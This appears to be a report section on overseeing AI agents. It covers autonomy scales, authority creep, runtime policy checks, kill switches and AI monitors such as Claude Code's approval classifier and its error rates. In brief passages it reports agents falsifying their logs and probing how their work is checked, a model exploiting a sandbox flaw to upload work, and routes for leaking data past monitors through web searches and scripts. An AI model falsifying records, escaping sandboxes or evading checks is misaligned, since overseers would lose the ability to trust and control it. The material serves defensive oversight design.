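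Identifiers depend on cooperation, because someone who wants to hide an agent's activity can remove its identifier or copy another agent's. A digital signature can prove who issued an identifier, but the agent's log may still be inaccurate. Agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, so the log should come from software that the agent can't alter.

Shared records would also reduce privacy. A permanent identifier would let every service that receives it combine information about the person using the agent, much as advertisers follow people between websites. A new identifier for each task would limit this tracking but make repeated misconduct by the same agent harder to notice.

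The most useful logs are also the most sensitive, because the inputs that helped Chen and colleagues' investigator locate errors would, in a company, include customer records and private emails. Organisations could share only the identifiers and times of requests, keep the content themselves and release it for a specific investigation. The shared data would show which systems took part in a failure, but probably not what went wrong. At the bank, a log that combines both agents' paths would also combine the information its barrier is meant to separate, so the bank would have to restrict that log to compliance staff who work on neither side.

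Anthropic wants the industry to develop privacy-preserving ways to link sessions. But in its own study, privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves, and their system automatically excluded any activity that too few customers shared. A dangerous use of agents by one or two customers would therefore not have appeared in the results.

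## How much autonomy agents are given

How much an agent can do without asking anyone matters more when its failures are hard to trace afterwards. The company deploying the agent partly decides this. With the same model, a company can make its quarterly-report agent ask before every query or let it run until it has sent the report to clients.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Claude Code can run with widely different amounts of autonomy. According to Anthropic, it can ask before each command, work inside a sandbox or skip all permission prompts. Skipping the prompts gives the agent more autonomy without making the model more capable.

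Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish autonomy from capability and from the range of actions an agent's tools allow. An agent that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision, while an agent with many powerful tools has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step.

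Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. Applied to the quarterly report, they would look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the report gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the work and asks the agent for help with particular queries or charts. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent divide the work. The manager can edit the agent's drafts or take over a task. |
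| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the manager which figures and competitors matter. The manager can comment or pause it, but may not be able to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval, such as sending the email. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes and sends the report. The manager can read the log and shut the agent down, but cannot redirect it. |

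Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions such as a closed sandbox. At level 4, someone must decide in advance which actions need approval or rely on the agent to recognise them. A disengaged user may also approve everything, and level 4 can then differ from level 5 in practice only by the click needed to approve.

One proposal for determining an agent's level is to run it on test tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If not, a user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds. This procedure partly measures capability, because an agent that never asks for anything but writes faulty queries would fail the first round, just as a capable agent that has to stop for permission would.

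### Scoring autonomy from code

Another approach is to read the harness code without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The first two attributes in the table concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The last column shows how closely the researchers agreed, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

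| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on their interaction | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
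| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Many of the scores come from specific settings. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications scored "higher" on human involvement and eight scored "higher" on actions, but all ten had some form of logging or display.

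Code inspection takes little effort and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent. It also shows the influence of defaults. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's original oversight settings, so the people who wrote those settings in effect chose how much autonomy many agents had.

Agreement was weakest on actions, which matter a great deal to a supervisor. Developers can add tools or use a second framework, and reviewers may miss what those additions allow. The code can also mislead reviewers about human involvement. In the quarterly-report system, the orchestrator might consult the manager at every step while its subagents query databases without consulting anyone. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. A setting that requires approval looks the same in the code whether the manager reads the requests or approves them without reading.

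### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on millions of interactions to examine how people use these settings. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because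 a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the tool calls that customers' own agents made on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

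That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of actions, not of runs. If the quarterly-report agent makes 200 tool calls and one of them emails the report to clients, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but each run still includes an irreversible action. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

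The study covers only one provider, and its data end in early 2026. Claude assigned the labels for complexity, human involvement and reversibility. In the researchers' checks, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so they treat the 87% and 67% figures as upper bounds. However, a customer may review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic cannot see.

### Newer measurements

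*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison. By September 2026, its dataset had almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Very long turns remained rare in Claude Code, where the median turn was about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

The two studies differ on whether agents or users stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In the public logs, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The developers in these logs are early adopters working on public projects, which may explain part of the difference.

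Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured autonomy by who made the decisions. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of those about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about five actions for novices and 12 for experts. A model also assigned these labels. This division of decisions is hard to place on the five-level scale, because the same user might be a collaborator on the plan and little more than an observer of its execution.

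Claude Code has also changed since the February study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have defaulted since 14 August to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. A session without human approval can therefore still have an automated check, which the February auto-approval figures don't reflect.

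### Do experienced users supervise more selectively, or less?

Auto-approval and interruptions both rise as users gain experience. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking actions in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also just be checking less.

Some evidence suggests that people choose where to direct their attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among those who answered the questions about permissions, 70.1% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect it.

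In the same survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The answers overlap, so some people apparently watch risky work closely and ignore the rest, which is sensible if they can tell which work is risky. The figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the true share who have become careless is higher.

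The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users who turn on auto-approval can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those who approve each action can also refuse a request. Suppose each turn involves three requests and a user refuses 3% of them. The user will refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³). Auto-approval removes those refusals, and an increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace less than half of them. The number of requests is invented, but the example shows that interruptions can rise while users stop the agent less often overall.

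In Anthropic's February study, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent a harmful or unauthorised action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Many users review an agent's work after its turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to or corrected the work after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar even when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced about 3.8 times as many detectable security flaws per line as those in which people wrote all of it. Differences between the projects could explain some of this gap, but frequent corrections don't catch every flaw.

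The evidence suggests that people have changed how they supervise agents, but it does not show that they catch as many problems as before. Supervision is also easier in software than in some other work, because people can test code before releasing it. But if an agent emails a quarterly report before a manager reviews it, the manager can only send a correction.

### How permissions loosen

An agent's autonomy can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the company starts with a cautious pilot:

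1. In January, the agent can read two sales tables and draft the report. The manager approves each query and sends the report personally.
2. By April, the manager has approved hundreds of queries without a problem and turns off approval for them.
3. In July, colleagues want staff costs and customer complaints in the report, so the company gives the agent access to four more tables.
4. In October, the manager is away on the day of the deadline. A deputy lets the agent email the report to staff, the board and an outside partner.

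Each change is easy to justify, but their effects multiply. The agent can now access six tables and email three groups of recipients, so there are 18 ways it could send data to the wrong people. In January there were none, because it could not send email. If nobody has repeated the original risk assessment, the company is still relying on safeguards meant for a drafting tool.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use the term "authority creep" for the gradual relaxing of rules on when an agent needs confirmation. They cite an account from financial services in which companies relaxed these rules until "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". One team owned the model, another the infrastructure and a third the policy, so nobody could establish who had authorised a disputed action. They consider this a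 dominant type of failure, though they cite only that one account.

Individual users of Claude Code have been loosening their settings in a similar way. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing every command. 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

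Software that learns from past approvals could lead agents to gain autonomy faster. If a manager clicks "allow" 50 times during a busy week, the software could approve the 51st request automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

An agent may also be able to loosen its own permissions by editing the files that contain them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs scientific work with agents and guards against this. Agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where the permissions are stored.

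Feng and colleagues propose certificates that could slow authority creep. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it. In the example, the new tables and access to email would both prompt a review. But the certificate wouldn't lapse when the manager stopped reading the requests, so the company would need another way to notice that.

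### What a single scale leaves out

A level of autonomy says little about how much harm an agent could do. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk:

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
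| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Even so, a company that focused mainly on its most autonomous agents would monitor those that handle meeting reminders more closely than those that work with chemicals.

Two actions of the same type can differ in how reversible they are. Salerno and colleagues point out that deleting a file with a backup is very different from making a permanent change to a system. They recommend that permission requests state whether the user can undo the action, and how.

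One level of autonomy can also cover several different rules. *PegasusAI Studio* uses a three-level scale, and its agents normally operate at "approve". At that level, an agent edits project files freely but always needs permission to submit a job to the computing system, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Cihon and colleagues had a related problem when scoring human involvement: they could not say whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click, because the answer may depend on what each approval covers.

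Manheim and Homewood discuss criticisms that levels of autonomy don't account for changing circumstances, misplaced trust and people losing track of what is happening. They trace these problems to the idea of a single decision loop that a person is either inside or outside. This idea leaves out most of the work of understanding the situation before deciding. For example, a manager who has lost track of the quarterly report may still be its official approver without knowing enough to judge the next request.

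A single autonomy level gives buyers and managers a limit they can understand, but a risk assessment needs more detail. For example, a company could let an agent preparing a quarterly report read sales tables freely, but make it ask before opening payroll data and require a manager's approval for every email to an outside address. "Level 4" would describe both this agent and one that asks only for passwords.

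## Rules checked before each action, and stopping an agent

A company usually limits what its quarterly-report agent can do through access control, a list of permitted actions that ordinary software enforces. The list might let the agent read the sales database, including a restricted table of one customer's confidential figures. It might also let the agent send email outside the company, because a partner firm gets a copy of every report.

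The agent needs both permissions, but together they make a leak possible. The company therefore wants to block outside email once the agent has opened that table. An access list can't express this rule, because it grants the same permissions whatever the agent did earlier. OpenAI similarly says that when models run for hours or days, checks on single actions are not enough to tell where the whole run is heading.

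### A policy that takes account of earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that depend on what the agent has already done. Each policy is a function that software evaluates before every action:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the execution path so far, with the input and output of each completed step.
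- s* is the proposed action. It has a type and an input but no output yet, because the agent hasn't carried it out.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning relevant facts that this agent's path doesn't contain, such as which files other agents have opened.

The function returns the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same inputs later gets the same score.

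The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops software of this kind, and the paper presents Kyvvu's product as its reference implementation. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need such software, though readers can check the paper's reasoning themselves.

Suppose the company labels its data from 0 (public) to 5 (most sensitive) and treats only emails to outside addresses as sending data out. One of the paper's example policies scores such an email by dividing the highest sensitivity the agent has read by the top of the scale. Any other action scores 0. A run might go like this:

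| Proposed action | Highest sensitivity read so far | Policy score | Access-control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for competitors' prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read regional sales (sensitivity 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the restricted table (sensitivity 4) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw the charts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the report to the partner | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0 |

The last column shows access control written as a policy. It returns 0 if the agent's list includes that type of action and 1 if it doesn't. It doesn't use P or Σ, so the email scores 0 whether or not the agent has opened the restricted table.

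The software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and the number of steps, instead of rereading the whole path each time. These values are stored outside the model's context window, so compaction can't remove them.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never email confidential figures", is not a policy in this sense. It is part of the text from which the model produces its next step, so it makes the model less likely to propose the email, but it can't stop the harness from sending an email the model does propose. Instructions are still useful because fewer bad proposals mean fewer chances for a check to fail. A policy check that the agent has to call itself can also fail to stop an action, because the agent may skip the call. Kaptein and colleagues count a check as enforcement only if every action must pass through it before running.

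### From scores to decisions

A company will have several policies, and the paper combines their scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Suppose a second policy discourages long runs, with a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 50 completed steps. The agent has completed four steps when it proposes the email, so this policy returns 0.08. The combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.82. The company might allow actions that score below 0.3, pause for a person's decision between 0.3 and 0.9, and block anything higher. The email would wait for the manager.

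The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40. If all ten react to the same fact, the real chance could still be 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They recommend first running a new policy in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything.

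Combining the scores also hides which policy caused the problem. Another example policy in the paper returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action without prior human approval. A policy that forbids the action outright also returns 1. The company would want to ask a person for approval in the first case and refuse the action in the second, so its software needs to keep each policy's score.

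The scores are also not real probabilities yet. The 0.8 in the example comes from a label somebody chose, not from a record of how often such emails leaked anything. Kyvvu's software treats its scores as measures of severity, because calibrating them as probabilities would require many past runs in which people had marked the violations.

This matters for the paper's larger aim of getting as much useful work as possible from all of a company's agents while keeping expected violations within a budget. Blocking every action would not meet that aim, because no work would get done. However, the paper measures each task by its score at the last step. If the agent emails the figures and then finishes with a harmless message to the manager, the data policy returns 0 at the last step, so the email isn't counted. A company would do better to count the highest score among the actions it let through.

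### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this technical sense, is a rule that a particular bad thing never happens. Every violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point in the run, and nothing later can repair it.

The proof follows from the monitor's limits. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks on its own. It can't predict the program's next step, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a forbidden state even if a later step might correct it. The monitor must also act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must have appeared by then.

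Schneider's first example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor moves from a "no file read" state to a "file read" state when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program at any attempt to send. The company needs almost the same rule for the report agent, which must not send an outside email after it has read the restricted table. More generally, as Basin (2012) points out, access rules that depend on earlier actions are safety properties.

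The rule "the partner must eventually receive the report" is not a safety property. The agent could always send the report at the next step, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule is definitely broken. Halting the agent would only guarantee that the report never arrives. A deadline of 5 pm on Friday would give the violation a definite time, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

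The rule "The report must not reveal the customer's figures" fails for a different reason. A report reveals the figures if different figures would have led to a different report, and a single run can't show that. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on outside email after the agent reads the table, but this also blocks a report that contains only public information. In the worked example, the email would score 0.8 even if the agent had left out the confidential figures.

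A monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some further rules. For example, if the agent finished without sending the report, the harness could send the latest draft itself, but it would have no simple rule for deciding whether the draft was fit to send.

### Ways around the checks

Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor covers every route to the forbidden action and the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule's author must identify them all. The policy in the worked example misses web searches, which send text to an outside server. An agent that reads the restricted table and then searches for the customer's name and order volume has disclosed both, but the policy scores that search as 0.

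The gap is larger when an agent runs code. The agent may write a script that reads the table and uploads it, then run the script as a single action. If the software records only "run code", it has no separate read and upload to compare. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in a sandbox that reports each operation for checking, though they say connecting the sandbox to the rule-checking software is an unsolved engineering problem.

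The sandbox also has to contain the agent. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on the upload. A barrier that has never failed may therefore fail when a company switches to a more persistent model.

Kaptein and colleagues assumed in March 2026 that current agents do not plan their actions to stay below a policy's thresholds, but they called this assumption fragile. The assumption looks weaker after the Hugging Face incident that July, in which most of the agents were trying to find out how a program would check their work.

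### Two working rule languages

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A condition can refer to what the agent has done so far, so the language can express the company's rule, which stops the agent before it emails someone outside the company if it has opened the restricted table.

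AgenticRei, a system Joshi and colleagues described in June 2026, uses deontic policies, which are rules about what an agent may, must and must not do. It can attach an obligation to a permission, so that an agent allowed to install software must tell the head of security afterwards. It can also waive an obligation in stated circumstances. When rules conflict, it records which takes priority. For example, a permission for agents with approval from a named compliance office can override a ban on exporting regulated data.

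AgenticRei's rules can cover whole classes of data. For example, a ban on reading health records automatically applies to genetic test results once somebody has listed them as a type of health record. But the system bases each decision on who is acting, the action and the resource, and doesn't track what the agent did earlier. To enforce the rule about the restricted table, the company would have to supply the agent's earlier reads as additional facts.

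Only AgentSpec has published error figures:

| | AgentSpec | AgenticRei |
|---|---|---|
| Risky programs flagged | 333 of 422 | Not measured |
| Flagged programs that reviewers judged harmless | 58 of 333 | Not measured |
| Hazardous robot tasks completed | 0% in all ten categories | Not measured |
| Safe robot tasks completed | 54.26%, down from 58.62% without rules | Not measured |
| Time per decision | About 1–3 milliseconds | Under 10 milliseconds |

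Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it wrote programs for 422 of them. The rules flagged 79% of those programs, or 91% after excluding two of the 25 risk categories, in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. But the rules flagged only three of 25 programs in the category for side-channel weaknesses, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing.

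The researchers wrote the rules for robots from descriptions of the hazards in the test. The perfect result therefore shows that the language can express those rules and that the software enforces them, but not how well the rules would work against a hazard nobody had listed.

Writing rules takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them, using a tenth of the risky cases as examples. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. For robots, the paper reports in one place that the rules caught 70.96% of dangerous cases and in another that they caught 95.56%, a figure it also gives as the share of alarms that were correct. The true error rates for robots are therefore unclear.

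One of the mistaken rules banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. Another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Rules for protecting system files sometimes covered only the files named in the examples. A model that wrote rules for the quarterly report might similarly protect this year's restricted table but not next year's.

Delay is a minor concern in both systems. The coding agent's average run took 25.4 seconds, so a three-millisecond check adds little. The AgenticRei figure comes from a preliminary test on one machine, with a simulated check of the agents' credentials. The larger burdens are writing the rules, labelling the data, and losing work when a rule blocks something harmless.

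### What happens after a breach

The mildest response is to refuse the action and let the agent continue. AgenticRei does this by returning a message that explains the violation. The agent keeps its work but may look for a way around the refusal. If it can't email the partner, it could save the report in a shared folder that the partner can open. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. In their scheme, blocking an action also ends the task, which prevents the agent from trying another path but loses unfinished work. A company could compromise by ending a run after a second refusal.

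The software can also pause and ask a person for approval. The approval becomes a step in the path, and later checks can take it into account if the rules provide for it. In the worked example, the email still scores 0.8 after the manager approves it, because the data policy considers only what the agent has read. Without an exception for approved emails, the software would ask again.

AgentSpec can also replace the action with one the rule's author has chosen, such as removing the customer's figures before sending the report. Or it can ask the model to reconsider, which leaves the decision to a model again.

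Obligations need a different response because an agent breaches them by not acting. AgenticRei registers the obligation before the agent receives the result of the permitted action, sets a deadline and alerts someone if the deadline passes. It doesn't force the agent to comply, a limit we would expect from Schneider's result.

The checking software can also fail. Kaptein et al. and Joshi et al. both recommend denying every action when that happens, rather than letting agents run unchecked. A fault in this one system can then stop every agent in the company, so a large deployment needs a backup.

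### Halting a run and undoing its effects

Stopping a whole run is harder than blocking one action, especially when a developer has thousands of agents running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends it the job's identifier. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because earlier permission checks are stored temporarily in a cache, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests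 from the jobs it covers. Those jobs include all of OpenAI's frontier research, but its public services have separate controls.

Cutting off the model's output works because an agent can't choose another step without it. But 35 seconds is long enough for Wang and colleagues' coding agent to finish an average run. The 35-second limit also starts only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had warnings weeks before it understood what its agents were doing, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

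Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the agent has emailed the report, the partner still has it. A script the agent started may keep running, because it no longer needs the model. Stopping halfway can itself cause damage, for example if the agent has deleted the old sales summary but not yet saved the new one.

Undoing an action therefore takes preparation. The company can keep backups, have the agent work on a copy of the data, or group database changes so that none takes effect until all are complete. In simulated robot trials, software built by Qin and colleagues recovered from 90.7% of failures without breaking any policy. It also detected 61.3% of violations while an action was under way, whereas the five methods they compared it with detected none at that stage. But they point out that some physical actions, such as dropping an object, can't be reversed.

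An email can't be reversed either, but the company can delay it. If the mail server holds every email to an outside address for ten minutes, stopping the agent within 35 seconds prevents the leak, provided that the stop also cancels the held emails.

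## AI models that monitor agents

Ordinary software can block every outside email once the quarterly-report agent has opened the restricted table, but it can't tell whether the report gives away the customer's figures. The sentence "our largest client in the north cut its orders by a third" might reveal them to a reader who knows the market, yet it contains no name or figure for a filter to find. The company could instead have a second language model read the draft and decide whether the email may go out.

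A second AI model that monitors an agent is useful where a rule depends on meaning, such as the rule that an agent may do only what its user authorised. Nobody can list in advance every phrase that permits an agent to delete a file. The monitor can interpret the user's words, but it can misinterpret them, and it may decide the same case differently on another day.

AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR wants to measure how well these monitors work, partly to determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

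### What a monitor can read

When the agent is about to email the report to the partner firm, a monitor could look at several kinds of evidence:

- Actions. The tool call contains the recipient and the text of the email. This is the evidence closest to the harm, but it may not show where the text came from.
- Tool results. The contents of the restricted table would let the monitor check whether the email repeats them. Tool results can also contain planted instructions, which might mislead the monitor as well as the agent.
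- Written reasoning. The agent may have written that the table is confidential and that the partner would find it useful anyway.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and messages between agents as things a monitor can check. A company that uses a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so that kind of monitoring is mostly available to the model's developers.

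A monitor can check an agent's action before or after it happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes blocking measures from "asynchronous monitoring", in which software reviews records of what agents have already done. A later review can use a slower model and consider the whole run, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent to a partner.

### Anthropic's approval classifier

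Claude Code's auto mode uses a blocking monitor. In the version that Anthropic described in 2026, the classifier is a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model with written instructions. A proposed action can go through three stages:

1. Exemptions. Reading and searching files need no check. Neither does editing files inside the project, because programmers can review those edits and reverse them. Users can exempt other actions, but auto mode suspends any exemption it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
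2. A fast check. The classifier produces a single token, which means either "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
3. A slower check. If the fast check would block the action, the classifier receives the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

The exemptions save time and money, but they also let an agent open a confidential file unchecked. The classifier checks only a later attempt to send the contents somewhere.

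The classifier judges the actions it checks using more than 20 default rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and instructions for deciding what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. The question "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order to fix it. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as safe, so a company has to list any of its own servers and services that it wants included.

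The instructions also tell the classifier to assess what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents.

### Why the classifier sees so little

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote, because a line such as "the manager approved this earlier" could sway the classifier's decision. It also removes the tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. A separate detector scans those results and, if it finds something suspicious, adds a warning to the agent's context.

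When a user says only "cancel my job", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the text was longer and contained the agent's own account of events. The classifier missed the fewest dangers when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

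When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, the harness ends the run.

### The measured error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
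|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces the number of blocked harmless actions from about 850 to about 40. It can only release actions that the fast check flagged, so it also lets more dangerous actions through.

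The 17% miss rate matters most to a user, and it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about four times as many cases to halve that range. Real cases are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in ordinary work, and someone has to record and label it.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the selection of cases could also bias the result. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used the overreach cases to tune the fast check and to choose the input the classifier receives, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases. AISI treats the results of a monitor it built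 to detect cheating in tests as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some instances.

The false-positive rate is more precise, but Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 actions include exempt ones, such as file reads. If they do, the classifier blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Users can probably avoid some of these errors by stating limits, such as "delete only the branches on my computer".

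Letting an agent try again after a refusal adds some risk. Suppose an agent proposes three dangerous versions of an action, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The classifier would block all three only 57% of the time (0.83³). The real figure is probably higher, because a reason for blocking the first version will often apply to the others. Anthropic permits retries because ending a long task after every mistaken block would make auto mode hard to use.

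### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong in most of the cases where it raises an alarm. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 checked actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Both numbers are assumptions, since no one has measured how common dangerous actions are at such a company. The error rates are Anthropic's:

- The monitor catches 83% of the 10 dangerous actions, or about 8.
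- It wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 99,990 harmless actions, or about 400.
- Of roughly 408 alarms, 8 are real, which is about 2%.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 (assumed) | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

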